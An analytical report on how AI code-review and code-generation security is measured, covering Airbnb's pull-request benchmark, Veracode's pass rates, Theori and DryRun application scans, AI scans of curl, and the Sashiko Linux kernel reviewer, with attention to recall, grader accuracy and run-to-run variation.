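The judging makes GPT-5.5's lead more doubtful. GPT-5.5 graded all the reviews, including its own, and nobody has checked its verdicts against human ones at scale or measured whether it favoured its own. On the pull requests, it returned "unknown" for seven of Sonnet's reviews and for one each of GPT-5.5's and Opus's. If all seven were successes, Sonnet would have found 20 vulnerabilities to GPT-5.5's 21. The judge may have had trouble matching Sonnet's findings to the tickets, because Sonnet tended to describe security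 flaws as odd or poor code.

### How the models worked and what they were told

Opus 4.7 often stopped almost immediately, according to the logs. On 21 of the 31 pull requests where it missed the vulnerability, it used its tools fewer than five times. The 12 on which it didn't use them at all were mostly small changes, such as a one-line edit to a parameter or a new switch for turning on a feature. Small changes can be dangerous because a single line that turns on a feature may expose an old function with no identity check.

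Sonnet and GPT-5.5 explored more, but they reported nothing on 74% of the pull requests where they missed the vulnerability. For Opus, the figure was 90%. The prompt probably contributed, because it instructed the model to report only vulnerabilities that the change introduced, ignore certain categories, and prefer missing a theoretical issue over generating noise. A model that suspected a flaw but couldn't trace every step of an attack could therefore leave it out and still be following the instructions.

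The prompt for the snapshots required much more work. The model had to list the places where outside requests enter the program, follow user input to dangerous operations, and check that every entry point had a working access control. All three models used their tools about twice as often as on the pull requests, and Opus's recall rose from 17.5% to 36.7%. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri compare 18% with 45% and conclude that Opus has an ability that the pull-request task doesn't trigger. But the 45% comes from a later run with a revised prompt, so the fair comparison is with 36.7%, which is a smaller gain.

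That gain also can't be attributed entirely to the instructions. The two tests used different code, and both prompts told the model to omit findings it was less than 70% confident in. On the snapshots, the model also started from a list of modified files. If these were the files the fix later changed, the list was a strong hint about where to look. To isolate the effect of the instructions, Airbnb would have to run both prompts on the same pull requests.

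Other results suggest that instructions matter. CodeRabbit, the company whose reviewer Chen and colleagues tested, says one change in Claude Opus 5 is that it takes review instructions literally, so conservative wording lowers recall. Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, used five different prompts to ask six models to find known flaws in four WordPress plugins (website add-ons). Prompts that named the type of flaw generally did better than open-ended ones, while longer, more detailed prompts made little difference. Naming the type gives away part of the answer, but a team could run a separate search for each common type.

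Opus 4.7 also did far better with CodeRabbit's own harness, catching the known issue in 68 of 100 cases, according to the company's *What Claude Opus 4.7 means for AI code review*. The tasks were different and CodeRabbit sells the product, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. Still, a team that saw only Airbnb's 17.5% might reject a model that mainly needed different instructions.

Some misses came more from a model's reasoning. Sonnet sometimes saw an access check on a neighbouring function and assumed that it covered the function under review. In one case, Sonnet and GPT-5.5 examined code that bypassed an authorisation check. Sonnet called it unconventional, while GPT-5.5 worked out that a caller who hadn't logged in could trigger a privileged operation for any user. On the snapshots, GPT-5.5 failed three times to report an unsafe setting of SnakeYAML, a Java library, although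 it read the file that used the setting each time. The setting can let an attacker run their own code, and Sonnet detected it reliably.

All three models consistently missed flaws that depended on business rules or on exhausting a server's resources. They also missed known vulnerabilities in outside packages, leaks of data fields that only the company knew to be sensitive, and attacks whose input passed through several services. Switching between these models wouldn't help. The reviewer would need more information, such as a feed of known vulnerabilities or a list of sensitive fields.

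### Real findings that earn no credit

A reviewer can miss the target vulnerability in a snapshot and still find something useful, because the repository may contain many vulnerabilities and only one counts in the test. In one case the ticket described a function that disclosed private messages. Sonnet instead reported eight problems, all about missing authorisation checks on five related functions in the same service. Sonnet reported an average of five problems on the snapshots where the judge ruled that it had missed the target, and never fewer than one.

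Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri conclude that Sonnet found several real vulnerabilities on most of these snapshots. They didn't verify this, because their framework measures recall, not precision. In 2025, Semgrep tested Claude Code with an older model. Many of Claude Code's reports of missing access checks looked correct at first, but only 13 of 59 were real. Airbnb could better estimate how many of Sonnet's extra findings are real by comparing them with all its tickets, including later ones, and having engineers test a sample of the rest.

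### Different findings from identical runs

The engineers ran each configuration only once, so their scores don't show how much results vary between runs. In Semgrep's 2025 experiment, three identical searches of one application for missing access checks produced 3, 6 and 11 findings, which only partly overlapped. If a scan misses a flaw that an earlier one found, a company's vulnerability tracker may record the flaw as fixed, then open a new ticket when a later scan finds it again.

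Newer models still give varying results when a test is repeated. Neef and colleagues ran their whole experiment three times. Claude Opus 4.6 found the known flaw in 55%, 70% and 65% of its 20 tests, and the open-weight model MiniMax M2.5 in 50%, 35% and 60%. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same result all three times in 95% of its tests, but in many of those it missed the flaw every time. In Snyk's repeated scans, Opus 4.6 on its medium setting reported all 25 of its matched findings every time, while Opus 4.7 on its maximum setting reported only 74% of its matched findings every time.

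Repeated scans of the same code can produce similar numbers of findings but report different vulnerabilities. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes ten identical scans of an old version of Pillow, an image library, with the small model GPT-5 mini. Each scan produced between 125 and 147 findings. The scanner had passed five known vulnerabilities to the model for judgement. A typical scan reported one of them, while the ten scans together reported four.

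*Agentic Security* (2026) explains why it is hard to remove this variation. A model makes many partly random choices during a review, such as which file to open next. If it makes L choices, and each has at most a probability κ of coming out the same way twice, then

P(two runs make all the same choices) ≤ κ^L.

With 500 choices and κ = 0.99, this probability is less than 1%. Lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls randomness, might raise κ to 0.995, but the probability would be only about 8%. Cutting the number of choices to 100, for example by having fixed rules select the files, would raise the probability to 37% with κ still at 0.99. Two runs can reach the same findings by different routes, so reports agree more often than these figures suggest.

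A team therefore has to decide what its recall figure means. If a reviewer has a 50% chance of finding a flaw on each run, five independent runs will find it at least once 97% of the time. But a product that reviews each change once will miss it half the time, so its recall is the average over the runs. Reviewing 40 pull requests five times also gives a steadier average for those 40, but less information than reviewing 200 different ones.

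### Building such a test elsewhere

If a team tunes its reviewer on the test cases, it can no longer trust the score. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri gave GPT-5.5 the logs and tickets for the missed vulnerabilities and asked it to improve the prompt. With the new prompt, GPT-5.5's recall on the pull requests rose from 52.5% to 57.5%, or two more vulnerabilities, while Sonnet found one fewer and Opus found the same number. None of these changes was statistically significant. The abstract gives 57% as GPT-5.5's result, even though the prompt was tuned on the same 40 cases.

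Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) reports much higher recall on the company's own past flaws. Its multi-agent scanner found 96% of 28 vulnerabilities in one Windows component and all seven in another. Seven out of seven is compatible with a true recall as low as 65%, by the method that reproduces Airbnb's intervals. Microsoft also built the agents from research on past vulnerabilities and their fixes, and wrote a special extension for the first component. If that work drew on the test cases, the scores are too high. Microsoft cautions that the results don't predict how many future flaws the scanner will find.

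An organisation with good records could build a more reliable test in these steps:

1. Collect confirmed vulnerabilities that have a ticket, a fix and the full code history. Note the type and source of each, so that gaps in the set are visible.
2. Confirm that each flaw is present before the fix and absent after it, by running a proof of concept where possible. Trace the introducing change for as many as time allows and have a person check it.
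3. Before anyone adjusts a prompt, set aside the most recent vulnerabilities as a held-out set. Keep related flaws on the same side of the split. Tune the reviewer on the older ones and use the held-out set only for the final measurement.
4. Run the reviewer several times with the prompt, tools and limits it will have in use, and without access to tickets or later code. Keep the logs.
5. Use a judge model from a different developer than the models under test. Have security engineers grade a sample of its verdicts and all the "unknown" ones.
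6. Add ordinary changes with no known flaw and have people check every report on them. This gives an estimate of false alarms, which the Airbnb study lacks.
7. Publish the counts and intervals for each type of flaw as well as the total.
8. Repeat the test whenever the model or prompt changes. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* advises developers to re-check a technique measured on one model before applying it to another. A provider can also update a model without changing its name.

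A small organisation may not have enough vulnerabilities for this. If Airbnb had held out 13 of its 40 pull requests and a reviewer had found seven of them, the interval would have run from 29% to 77%. With so few cases, it may be better to skip tuning and use the whole set for measurement. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri also suggest planting flaws in pull requests that nobody will merge. A team can then create as many cases as it wants and know which change introduced each flaw, but planted flaws may be easier to find than accidental ones. Microsoft's scanner found all 21 flaws the company had planted in a practice driver.

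## Veracode's secure-coding test and the flaws found in whole applications

Developers cite benchmark scores for the models that write their code as well as for those that review it. Since July 2025, Veracode, a company that sells security scanners, has tested whether models write secure code. In October 2026, the 18 models it tested had an average pass rate of 62%, up from 56% in July, and the best two scored 73%. The test uses short tasks and covers only four types of weakness. Two other security companies, Theori and DryRun Security, examined whole applications built by AI agents and found many flaws of types the test doesn't cover, such as missing access checks and missing limits on how much work a server will do.

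### Eighty short tasks

Veracode's *October 2025 GenAI Code Security Report Update* (2025) describes a test of 80 tasks, five for each combination of four programming languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four weaknesses:

- SQL injection, where an attacker inserts commands into a database query.
- Weak cryptography, where a program protects data with a method that attackers can break.
- Cross-site scripting, where a website displays one user's text without removing hidden code, which then runs in another visitor's browser.
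- Log injection, where a program copies a user's text into its log unaltered, so that an attacker can forge entries.

Each task is a function with some code missing and a comment describing what that code should do. In one Python example, the function must use a user's number to fetch their record from a database. As in AWS's database example, a model can paste the number into the command, which is unsafe, or send it separately. Both versions fetch the right record. The prompt doesn't mention security because Veracode wants to know which version a model chooses by default. Veracode then runs its own static analyser on the finished function, and the model passes if the analyser doesn't report the weakness that the task tests for.

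Veracode wrote every task so that a model could go wrong in a particular way. Much ordinary code offers no such opportunity, so the failure rate, 38% in October, is not the share of AI-written code that is vulnerable. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) adds that the company tests raw models, without the extra tools or human review a development team might have. Veracode also checks only whether the function compiles, not whether it works, so a model could pass a database task by never running the query. The company read a small sample of answers and found this to be extremely rare.

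### The spread behind the average

Pass rates differ far more between weaknesses than between models. The table combines figures from Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), its July *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), and its October announcement (2026).

| Weakness | Spring 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 86% | 87% | 87% |
| SQL injection | 82% | 83% | 84% |
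| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 13% | 12% | 13% |

A model that passed every task on SQL injection and cryptography and failed every other task would score 50%. In July, six of the 11 models scored between 50% and 53%. A model that scored 73% could still have failed every log injection task, since those make up a quarter of the test.

The rates in the table probably cover older models as well as the 18 behind the 62%. The test has the same number of tasks for each weakness, so the four October rates would average about 62% if they covered only those 18 models, but they average 50.5%. If older models are included, the newest ones do better on the two hard weaknesses than the table suggests. Even if they had passed every task on SQL injection and cryptography, they would have needed to average 24% on the other two to reach 62% overall. Veracode says that cross-site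 scripting drove the improvement, which is plausible, but a rise from 15% to 18% on that weakness would add less than one point to the overall average.

The new record is also a smaller improvement than the announcement implies. Veracode gives the previous high as 68%, although its own results from October 2025 put GPT-5 Mini at 72%. A one-point difference is about one task out of 80. By the formula used for Airbnb's results, the margin of error on a score of 73% is about 10 points, so the scores are too close to rank the leading models reliably. The July and October averages also cover different sets of models, so part of the rise may come from which models Veracode chose to test.

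Veracode's explanation for the low rates has changed. In the spring, it said models failed on cross-site scripting and log injection because both require following data across many lines and files. In October, it called cross-site scripting the easiest vulnerability to fix through pattern recognition. The tasks may also contribute to the low rates. Veracode acknowledges that a model may not be able to tell which variables hold text from users, and a single function often doesn't show this. Risse and colleagues raised the same problem for detecting flaws in single functions. A cautious programmer would clean the text anyway, so the failures still matter, but some may reflect missing information more than a lack of skill.

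### Theori's 28 applications

Theori's *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code* (2026) covers 28 complete applications. Five models from Anthropic and OpenAI built 27 small ones from scratch. These were link shorteners, built from a careful specification Theori wrote, and message boards, built from a prompt that was little more than "make me a simple board". The 28th was Gnuboard7, a large website system that an AI had restructured and tried to make more secure. Theori scanned each application once with Xint, its own automated testing product.

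Xint produced 8,827 detections and merged the duplicates, leaving 513 distinct findings. Theori re-examined these and rejected 79 (15%), which left 434 confirmed flaws. Nearly all of the 95% drop from detections to confirmed flaws came from merging duplicates, so it is not the scanner's false-positive rate.

The meaning of "confirmed" is less clear. Theori says in its description of the method that it wrote proofs of concept and proved that attackers could exploit the 434 flaws, but it says in its caveats that the flaws are "not exploit-proven" and that nobody ran live exploits. The caveats also give the share of rejected findings as about 4%, not 15%. The safest interpretation is that Theori checked each flaw against the source code and judged it to be real. SecurityWeek's *Vibe-Coded Apps Riddled With Exploitable Security Flaws* nevertheless called all 434 exploitable.

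| Type of flaw | 27 small applications | Gnuboard7 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource exhaustion | 71 (36%) | 22 (9%) | 93 (21%) |
| Access control | 22 (11%) | 66 (28%) | 88 (20%) |
| Reaching forbidden files, sites or services | 10 (5%) | 44 (18%) | 54 (12%) |
| Injection | 3 (2%) | 41 (17%) | 44 (10%) |
| Exposure of sensitive data | 25 (13%) | 18 (8%) | 43 (10%) |
| Other | 65 (33%) | 47 (20%) | 112 (26%) |
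| Total | 196 | 238 | 434 |

In the small applications, the most common type of flaw was resource exhaustion, where a user can overload the server, for example by requesting every record at once. In Gnuboard7, access-control flaws were the most common, and they let people read or change data without permission. For instance, someone who managed one board could edit another.

Theori expected many injection flaws, including cross-site scripting. It found three across the small applications and 41 in Gnuboard7, so its report that such flaws barely showed up is true of the small applications but not of Gnuboard7. In the small applications, the models chose safe database methods without being told to.

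The three injection flaws Theori counted don't necessarily contradict Veracode's 18% pass rate for cross-site scripting. Theori didn't count the places where a model could have introduced a flaw, so its figures don't give a pass rate. A web framework may also clean text automatically before displaying it, whereas a model that fills in a single function may have to write that code itself.

Theori concludes that access control breaks down as applications grow. The share of access-control flaws rose from 11% to 28%, partly because resource exhaustion made up a smaller share of the flaws in Gnuboard7. With resource exhaustion excluded, the share of access-control flaws still rises from 18% to 31%. But Gnuboard7 is only one application, and it differed from the others in more than size. It was a rewrite of existing software, so some of its flaws may be older than the AI's changes.

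Resource exhaustion was the most common flaw, but it accounted for only three of the 23 flaws that Xint rated as critical in the small applications. Eleven were exposed secrets, such as a default key that lets an attacker forge proof of being logged in. Theori cautions that many of the resource flaws do harm only if the application holds a lot of data.

### DryRun's 30 pull requests

Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* describes a smaller study by DryRun Security. DryRun gave Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini realistic specifications with no security guidance, and each built a web application for tracking children's allergies and an online racing game. DryRun scanned each of the 30 pull requests with its own AI reviewer, which reported at least one vulnerability in 26 of them.

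The reviewer reported 143 issues across 38 scans, but it may have counted some flaws more than once, because some scans apparently covered the whole code both before and after the work. The six final versions contained 53 issues in total. The starting code for the allergy tracker already had nine, and Codex's final version had eight.

Every agent wrote code to limit how often a user could send requests, but none connected it to the application. In all three games, the agents wrote a login check for ordinary web requests but not for WebSocket connections, which stay open so players can exchange data continuously. The games also accepted scores and balances from the player's browser without checking them, so a player could falsely claim to have won.

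### Why short tasks leave these flaws out

The agents' request limiters would probably have passed a test made of short tasks, because each limiter could have been correct as a function. The mistake was that no other code used them.

A short task also needs an answer that a grader can recognise. For SQL injection, the safe method is much the same in every program. Access control has no standard answer, because each application has its own rules about who may read what. Somebody has to state these rules before a model can follow them or a grader can check them. The same is true of business rules, such as whether a game should trust a score from the player's browser. Veracode left out path manipulation, where an attacker chooses which file a program opens, because only somebody who knows the application can say which files are legitimate.

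Resource limits depend on numbers that may not be in the code. Andrew Wesie, Theori's chief technology officer, points out in Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app* that a model needs information on how many requests per second the system should handle. A function that returns all of a customer's invoices is harmless if each customer has 20, but could stop the server if one has two million.

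Large applications are also harder to secure because they have to apply the same rule in many places. Suppose a model has a 99% chance of writing the correct access check at each point where requests enter the program, independently of the other points. An application with 10 such points has about a 90% chance of containing no mistakes (0.99¹⁰). With 300 points, the chance falls to about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰), and the application has three mistakes on average. The same model can therefore build a secure small application and an insecure large one, which may partly explain what Theori saw.

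A benchmark could cover such flaws by having models build whole applications from a specification that states the rules, then testing the running programs. A script could log in as one customer and request another's invoice, or send 10,000 requests in a minute. These tests take much more work to write than a function with a gap for the model to fill, and they cover only the rules that somebody thought to test.

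### Static analysers as graders

Veracode relies on a static analyser for every verdict, and many researchers do the same. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) lists nine studies of AI-written code published at leading software engineering venues in 2025. Eight of them used static analysers, and four of those eight included no manual inspection.

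Firouzi and Ghafari tested how accurate this kind of grading is, using 1,080 Python samples that GPT-4o, an older model, had written for 108 tasks, each aimed at one weakness. One reviewer read all the samples and another independently read 108 of them, and the two agreed closely. The reviewers found that 61% of the samples were free of the weakness in question. The analyser Semgrep classed 60% as secure, and CodeQL classed 80%.

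Only 65% of Semgrep's verdicts on individual samples matched the reviewers', although its total was almost correct. For CodeQL the figure was 61%, which a program that called every sample secure would also have scored.

The totals agreed because Semgrep's mistakes cancelled out. Firouzi and Ghafari report a recall of 54% and a precision of 52% for it, which means it raised about as many false alarms as it missed real flaws.

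| | Semgrep reports a flaw | Semgrep reports nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable samples | 227 | 194 | 421 |
| Secure samples | 210 | 449 | 659 |
| Total | 437 | 643 | 1,080 |

Semgrep missed 194 vulnerable samples and wrongly flagged 210 secure ones, so its total count of vulnerable samples was off by only 16. Calculated from the counts, Semgrep was right on 63% of samples and CodeQL on 68%. The published match rates differ somewhat, but by either measure each tool was wrong on roughly a third of the samples or more.

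In one sample, GPT-4o wrote a check meant to ensure that a website redirected visitors only to a trusted address. An attacker could get around the check by writing the trusted name, then an @ sign, then the name of a hostile site, but neither tool reported a risk.

A grader this inaccurate also makes models look more alike than they are. With Semgrep's error rates, two models whose code was secure 80% and 40% of the time would get pass rates of about 64% and 55%, shrinking a 40-point gap to nine points.

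Veracode's grading is probably better than this. Firouzi and Ghafari included many types of weakness, and the analysers may not have had suitable rules for all of them. Veracode says it chose its four weaknesses partly because its analyser is very accurate on them, making manual review unnecessary. That choice reduces grading errors but also limits the test to flaws the analyser can detect. Outsiders could check Veracode's accuracy claim by reading a random sample of the answers, including some that passed.

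### Security companies measuring with their own tools

Veracode, Theori and DryRun each measured AI-written code with a security product they sell. A high count of flaws helps them sell these products, and each company also has a reason to emphasise the flaws its own tool finds best.

Veracode's claims about products are its least reliable. Its co-founder Chris Wysopal says that a model with a 60% pass rate plus Veracode's scanning is "more accurate" than one with a 73% pass rate and no verification. The company's test can't support this comparison, because the same scanner grades the code. If a team fixed everything the scanner reported, its code would score close to 100% whichever model had written it, even though the flaws that the scanner misses would remain.

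Totals such as 434 flaws or 26 out of 30 pull requests depend on what each company's tool counts as a flaw, so another tool might give quite different numbers. Because the three companies didn't have human developers do the same work, their results also don't show that AI-written code is less secure than human-written code.

The large gap in pass rates between weaknesses in Veracode's test is more trustworthy. If models avoided cross-site scripting as often as SQL injection, with a true pass rate of 84%, the scanner would have to be wrongly rejecting nearly four fifths of the safe answers on cross-site scripting. An error rate that high is unlikely for a weakness that Veracode chose because its scanner handles it well.

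The specific flaws reported in whole applications are also fairly reliable findings, because anyone with the code can check them, for example by looking at whether an application uses its request limiter. Theori and DryRun found missing request limits and missing access checks using different tools on different applications, which suggests that the findings don't depend on one scanner. How common these flaws are across AI-written software remains uncertain.

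A developer who wants to cite a pass rate can list the flaws that would do the most harm in the product and mark the ones the test covers. For the invoice program, Veracode's test covers SQL injection and cross-site scripting. It doesn't cover a customer reading somebody else's invoice, a negative quantity that turns a bill into a refund, or a request for so many invoices that the server stops. The developer needs separate tests for those.

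## Repeated AI scans of curl and AI review of Linux kernel patches

In May 2026, an AI scan of curl, a program that billions of devices use to transfer data over the internet, listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The project's maintainers accepted only one. By mid-November, they had published more than two dozen others that were already in the code during the scan, several of them over 15 years old. The scan's short list was therefore poor evidence that curl had few flaws left. Another AI tool, Sashiko, reviews changes to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. In a test based on 1,000 past fixes, it found 53.6% of the bugs. Its developers compared this favourably with human review, but the test included only bugs that human reviewers had missed.

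### From the first AI scans to Mythos

curl has about 176,000 lines of C code, and its developers had tested it heavily for years before they tried AI. They ran static analysers on it, as well as fuzzing tools, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs to make it fail. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, describes the next stage in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). Over eight to ten months, searches with AI tools, mainly AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security, led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes. Stenberg thinks that a dozen or more of these bugs were vulnerabilities that received a CVE number.

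In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and gave only selected organisations access, because it considered the model dangerously good at finding security flaws. Stenberg accepted an offer to use it on curl but never got access, so someone who already had it ran the scan and sent him the results on May 6. Several copies of the model had read the files in parallel, and the system had checked every suspected flaw against the source code before listing it.

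curl's security team spent several hours on the five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Three were shortcomings that curl's documentation already describes, and one was an ordinary bug. The fifth was a real vulnerability of low severity. The scan also turned up about twenty bugs that it didn't class as vulnerabilities, with barely any false alarms among them. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing", because he saw no evidence that it found more advanced flaws than the earlier tools had.

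### Old flaws that the scan missed

curl published 18 vulnerabilities with its June release, which Stenberg, in *Release presentation*, calls a project record. Ten more followed in September. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026), Stenberg announced a still larger batch for October.

Most of these flaws were not new. curl's vulnerability table lists 46 that affect version 8.20.0, which came out a week before the Mythos results and must have contained nearly the same code that Mythos scanned. Eighteen are the June flaws, including the one Mythos found, and people may have reported some of the others before the scan. curl published the remaining 28 later, though one may be in wcurl, a companion script outside the folders that Mythos searched.

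The table shows eight of the later flaws, all of low severity, using curl's data and its advisory *CVE-2026-18924* (2026).

| What can go wrong | In curl since | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| A hostile server makes curl upload data left over from another transfer | 7.15.0 (2005) | AISLE |
| A server overwrites a local file that curl should protect | 7.20.0 (2010) | AISLE |
| curl uses released memory after a failed FTP listing | 7.21.0 (2010) | AISLE |
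| curl uses released memory when a server pushes data over HTTP/2 | 7.44.0 (2015) | Stephan Zeisberg |
| Deeply nested form data crashes the program | 7.56.0 (2017) | AISLE |
| curl gives an application a web address with a password in it | 7.62.0 (2018) | AISLE |
| A hostile server makes curl send memory from beyond its buffer | 7.86.0 (2022) | Anthropic, with Claude |
| An overlong cookie makes curl ignore the rest of a cookie file | 8.7.0 (2024) | AISLE |

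Another October flaw, which could send a website's login details to a proxy (a server that passes on traffic), dated from 2003. One of the June flaws dated from 2001 and sometimes made curl reuse a connection even though the user had changed the associated private key. AISLE found that flaw too, possibly before the Mythos scan.

If there were 28 to 46 flaws and Mythos found one, its recall was 2% to 4%. This is far below any model's score on SecPRBench, but Mythos had to search the whole program, while a reviewer on SecPRBench reads a single change that contains a flaw. The earlier AI tools had also removed many of the easier flaws, so the remaining ones were probably harder to find than average.

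The Mythos results were particularly misleading about memory safety. They reported no memory-safety vulnerabilities and attributed this to curl's many protections, such as limits on the size of its buffers. They also listed HTTP/2 and FTP among the areas the scan had covered, FTP in "full depth". Yet the table includes a use-after-free bug in each of those areas, and both bugs were already in the code at the time of the scan. "Covered" evidently meant only that the model had read the code for these areas, not that it had found the flaws in it.

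A correct finding that curl had no memory errors would still have left most of its flaws undiscovered. In November, Stenberg reported in *Actual curl rewrites in rust* that the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities so far in 2026. A memory-safe language, which automatically prevents memory errors, would probably have avoided only 14 of them.

Luna Tong of Anthropic reported the most serious flaw of the period on September 15. To exploit it, an attacker needs a victim to upload data to a hostile server. The server pauses the upload, sends part of a reply and cancels the transfer. curl then keeps a pointer to the memory that described the transfer after the application has released that memory. While closing down, curl can download the server's data into the same memory and follow an address in it, which lets the server run its own code on the victim's machine. Stenberg considers a successful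 attack very unlikely because it needs an upload of roughly the right size and a particular pattern of memory use. He expects most attempts would only crash the program. The maintainers still rated the flaw's severity high, the first such rating since 2023. The flaw may or may not have been in the code that Mythos scanned.

### Forty-five more reports from Anthropic

Tong had used OSS-Scanner, an Anthropic service that repeatedly scans important open-source projects. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that curl joined the service at the end of October. On November 5, curl's maintainers received an email with 45 claimed vulnerabilities, one of medium severity and the rest low, along with 23 ordinary bugs.

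The maintainers confirmed five of the 45 reports as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its proposed patch would have created the vulnerability it described.

The scanner's precision was therefore 11% counting only vulnerabilities, but 91% counting any real problem, since 41 of the 45 reports described one. A developer who quotes either figure has to state what it counts. In this case, the scanner was good at identifying real problems but bad at judging their severity. Stenberg says that AI tools are generally poor at telling a bug from a vulnerability, and that human reporters are too.

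The curl maintainers had also recently raised their standard for what counts as a vulnerability. AI tools often combine options in ways that no real application would, and the maintainers now tend to class the resulting problems as ordinary bugs. This policy reduces the number of published vulnerabilities even if the code stays the same, so the five confirmed flaws in November are hard to compare with the one in May.

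Stenberg says that AI reports of imaginary flaws have practically disappeared from curl since spring 2026. The difficulty now is the number of accurate reports, because a scan improves the software only as fast as people can check and fix what it finds. The maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July so that they could rest and catch up on other work. Since late October, they have asked people to submit low- and medium-severity reports publicly so that others can help assess them. Eleven of the problems OSS-Scanner found were still unfixed when Stenberg wrote about it.

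### Clean software or a weak scan

If a program contains N flaws and a scan has recall r, the scan will find about N × r of them. One confirmed flaw is the expected result of either a perfect scan of a program with one flaw or a scan with 2% recall of a program with 50 flaws. The number of findings can't distinguish these cases without separate evidence about N or r.

SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* reports disagreement about the May result. Some security specialists attributed the short list to curl's long history of testing. Others thought a model as capable as Anthropic claimed should have found more, and one commenter called it "highly improbable" that Mythos had found the only remaining vulnerability. Erik Cabetas of Include Security said several organisations with access to the model had told him of results similar to curl's.

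The later discoveries show that the commenter was right about curl, but not that Mythos was worse than the other tools. AISLE's engineers had spent about a year on curl, and their work has led to 35 published vulnerabilities, more than anyone else has found in it. Mythos had one scan, which Stenberg calls an initial one, and a second might have found different flaws. Other researchers also had months longer to search, perhaps with newer models. Stenberg also points out that the first tools had many more easy bugs to find.

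A better test of the tools would run each one on the version that Mythos scanned, with the same budget and number of attempts. The maintainers could then count how many known flaws each tool found. To learn how much the earlier fixes mattered, researchers could run Mythos on a version of curl from before the AI scans began. If it found most of the flaws that AISLE, ZeroPath and Codex Security had reported, the fixes would explain much of the short list in May, but if it missed most of them, the scan itself was weak. Mythos's training data may include some of the fixes, so this test should use only flaws that became public after its training ended.

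Mythos found far more in Mozilla's Firefox browser than in curl, helping Mozilla discover more than 270 vulnerabilities, according to SecurityWeek. This is good evidence that Mythos can find many flaws in some software, which contradicts the strongest sceptical view, that the model is useless for this work. But it doesn't show how much of the difference arose because curl's flaws had already been found and fixed. Firefox is also much larger than curl, and Mozilla may have searched for longer or counted minor problems that curl's maintainers would have rejected. The scan's recall is unknown, because nobody knows how many flaws it missed.

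For curl users, the severity of the missed flaws matters as well as their number. All eight flaws in the table have low severity, and SecurityWeek found no public reports of attackers exploiting any of the 188 vulnerabilities that curl had published by May. A scan can therefore miss dozens of flaws in a program whose flaws have so far done little harm. That good record can't be credited to the scan, though, and a single serious flaw could end it.

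### Estimating the flaws that remain

One way to estimate how many flaws remain is to compare the findings of two reviewers. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back. If a fifth of the fish in a second catch have marks, the first catch probably contained about a fifth of the fish in the lake.

Suppose that reviewer A finds n1 flaws, reviewer B finds n2, and m of these are the same. Then

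total number of flaws ≈ n1 × n2 / m.

For example, if reviewer A finds 30 flaws and reviewer B finds 20, with 12 in common, then B has found 12 of A's 30, or 40%. If A's flaws are typical, B has found about 40% of all the flaws, so there are about 20 / 0.4 = 50 in total. Together the reviewers have found 30 + 20 − 12 = 38, which leaves about 12 undiscovered.

The estimate is too low if the reviewers tend to miss the same flaws. Suppose the program has 100 flaws, 50 of which neither reviewer can recognise. A finds 60% of the other 50 and B finds 40%, independently of each other. A again finds 30, B finds 20, and both find 12 of the same flaws. The formula still gives 50, but 62 flaws remain undetected instead of 12. These three counts are the same in both cases, so no calculation from them can distinguish the two.

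SecPRBench shows how large this error can be, because the researchers know all 265 flaws. GPT-6 sol found 202 of them and GPT-5.6 sol found 148, with 144 in common. The formula gives a total of about 208. Together, the models found 206, so a team relying on the estimate would expect about two flaws to remain unfound, when 59 did.

The estimate will instead be too high if the reviewers specialise. If one finds mostly memory errors and the other mostly logic errors, their findings will overlap little even if together they have found nearly everything. The estimate is also unstable when the overlap is small. If A and B had eight flaws in common instead of 12, the estimate would be 75 instead of 50.

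The published curl scans can't provide such an estimate, because the maintainers fixed the flaws from one scan before the next. A later tool could not find the same flaws, so we can't infer anything from the lack of overlap. To use the method, the project would have to run two reviewers on the same version and compare their findings before fixing anything.

curl could instead count how often separate researchers report the same flaw before the maintainers have fixed it. But Stenberg says that every one of the hundreds of reports from recent months involved AI. He also describes how researchers give each newly published flaw to their models and search for similar mistakes. People who use similar models and start from the same examples will probably miss many of the same flaws, which would make the estimate too low. A team could still use it as a rough minimum, since a high figure from such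 similar reviewers would be a clear sign that a lot of flaws remain.

### Sashiko and the bugs that people missed

Sashiko is an open-source AI reviewer that belongs to the Linux Foundation. Kernel developers send proposed changes, called patches, to public mailing lists, where other developers comment on them. According to Sashiko's service page, it reviews every patch sent to the main kernel list, and Google pays for the computing. The model first analyzes what a patch is meant to do and whether the code does it. It then checks separately for mistakes in logic, memory use, timing, security and hardware handling. Another stage merges duplicate concerns and tries to prove or disprove each one. Finally, Sashiko writes its findings as an ordinary email reply to the developer.

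To test Sashiko, its developers took the 1,000 most recent kernel changes marked as fixing an earlier bug. Using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Sashiko found 53.6% of the bugs that those changes fixed. Most of the bugs were presumably unrelated to security, since the developers didn't restrict the test to security bugs. With 1,000 cases, the margin of error is about three percentage points, much smaller than in Airbnb's test.

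The documentation claims that Sashiko is "in some sense" already above the human level, because all of these bugs had passed human review. But that is true only because of how the developers chose the sample. The test includes only bugs that needed a later fix, and a bug that a human reviewer catches never enters the kernel to need one, so human reviewers were certain to score zero however good they are.

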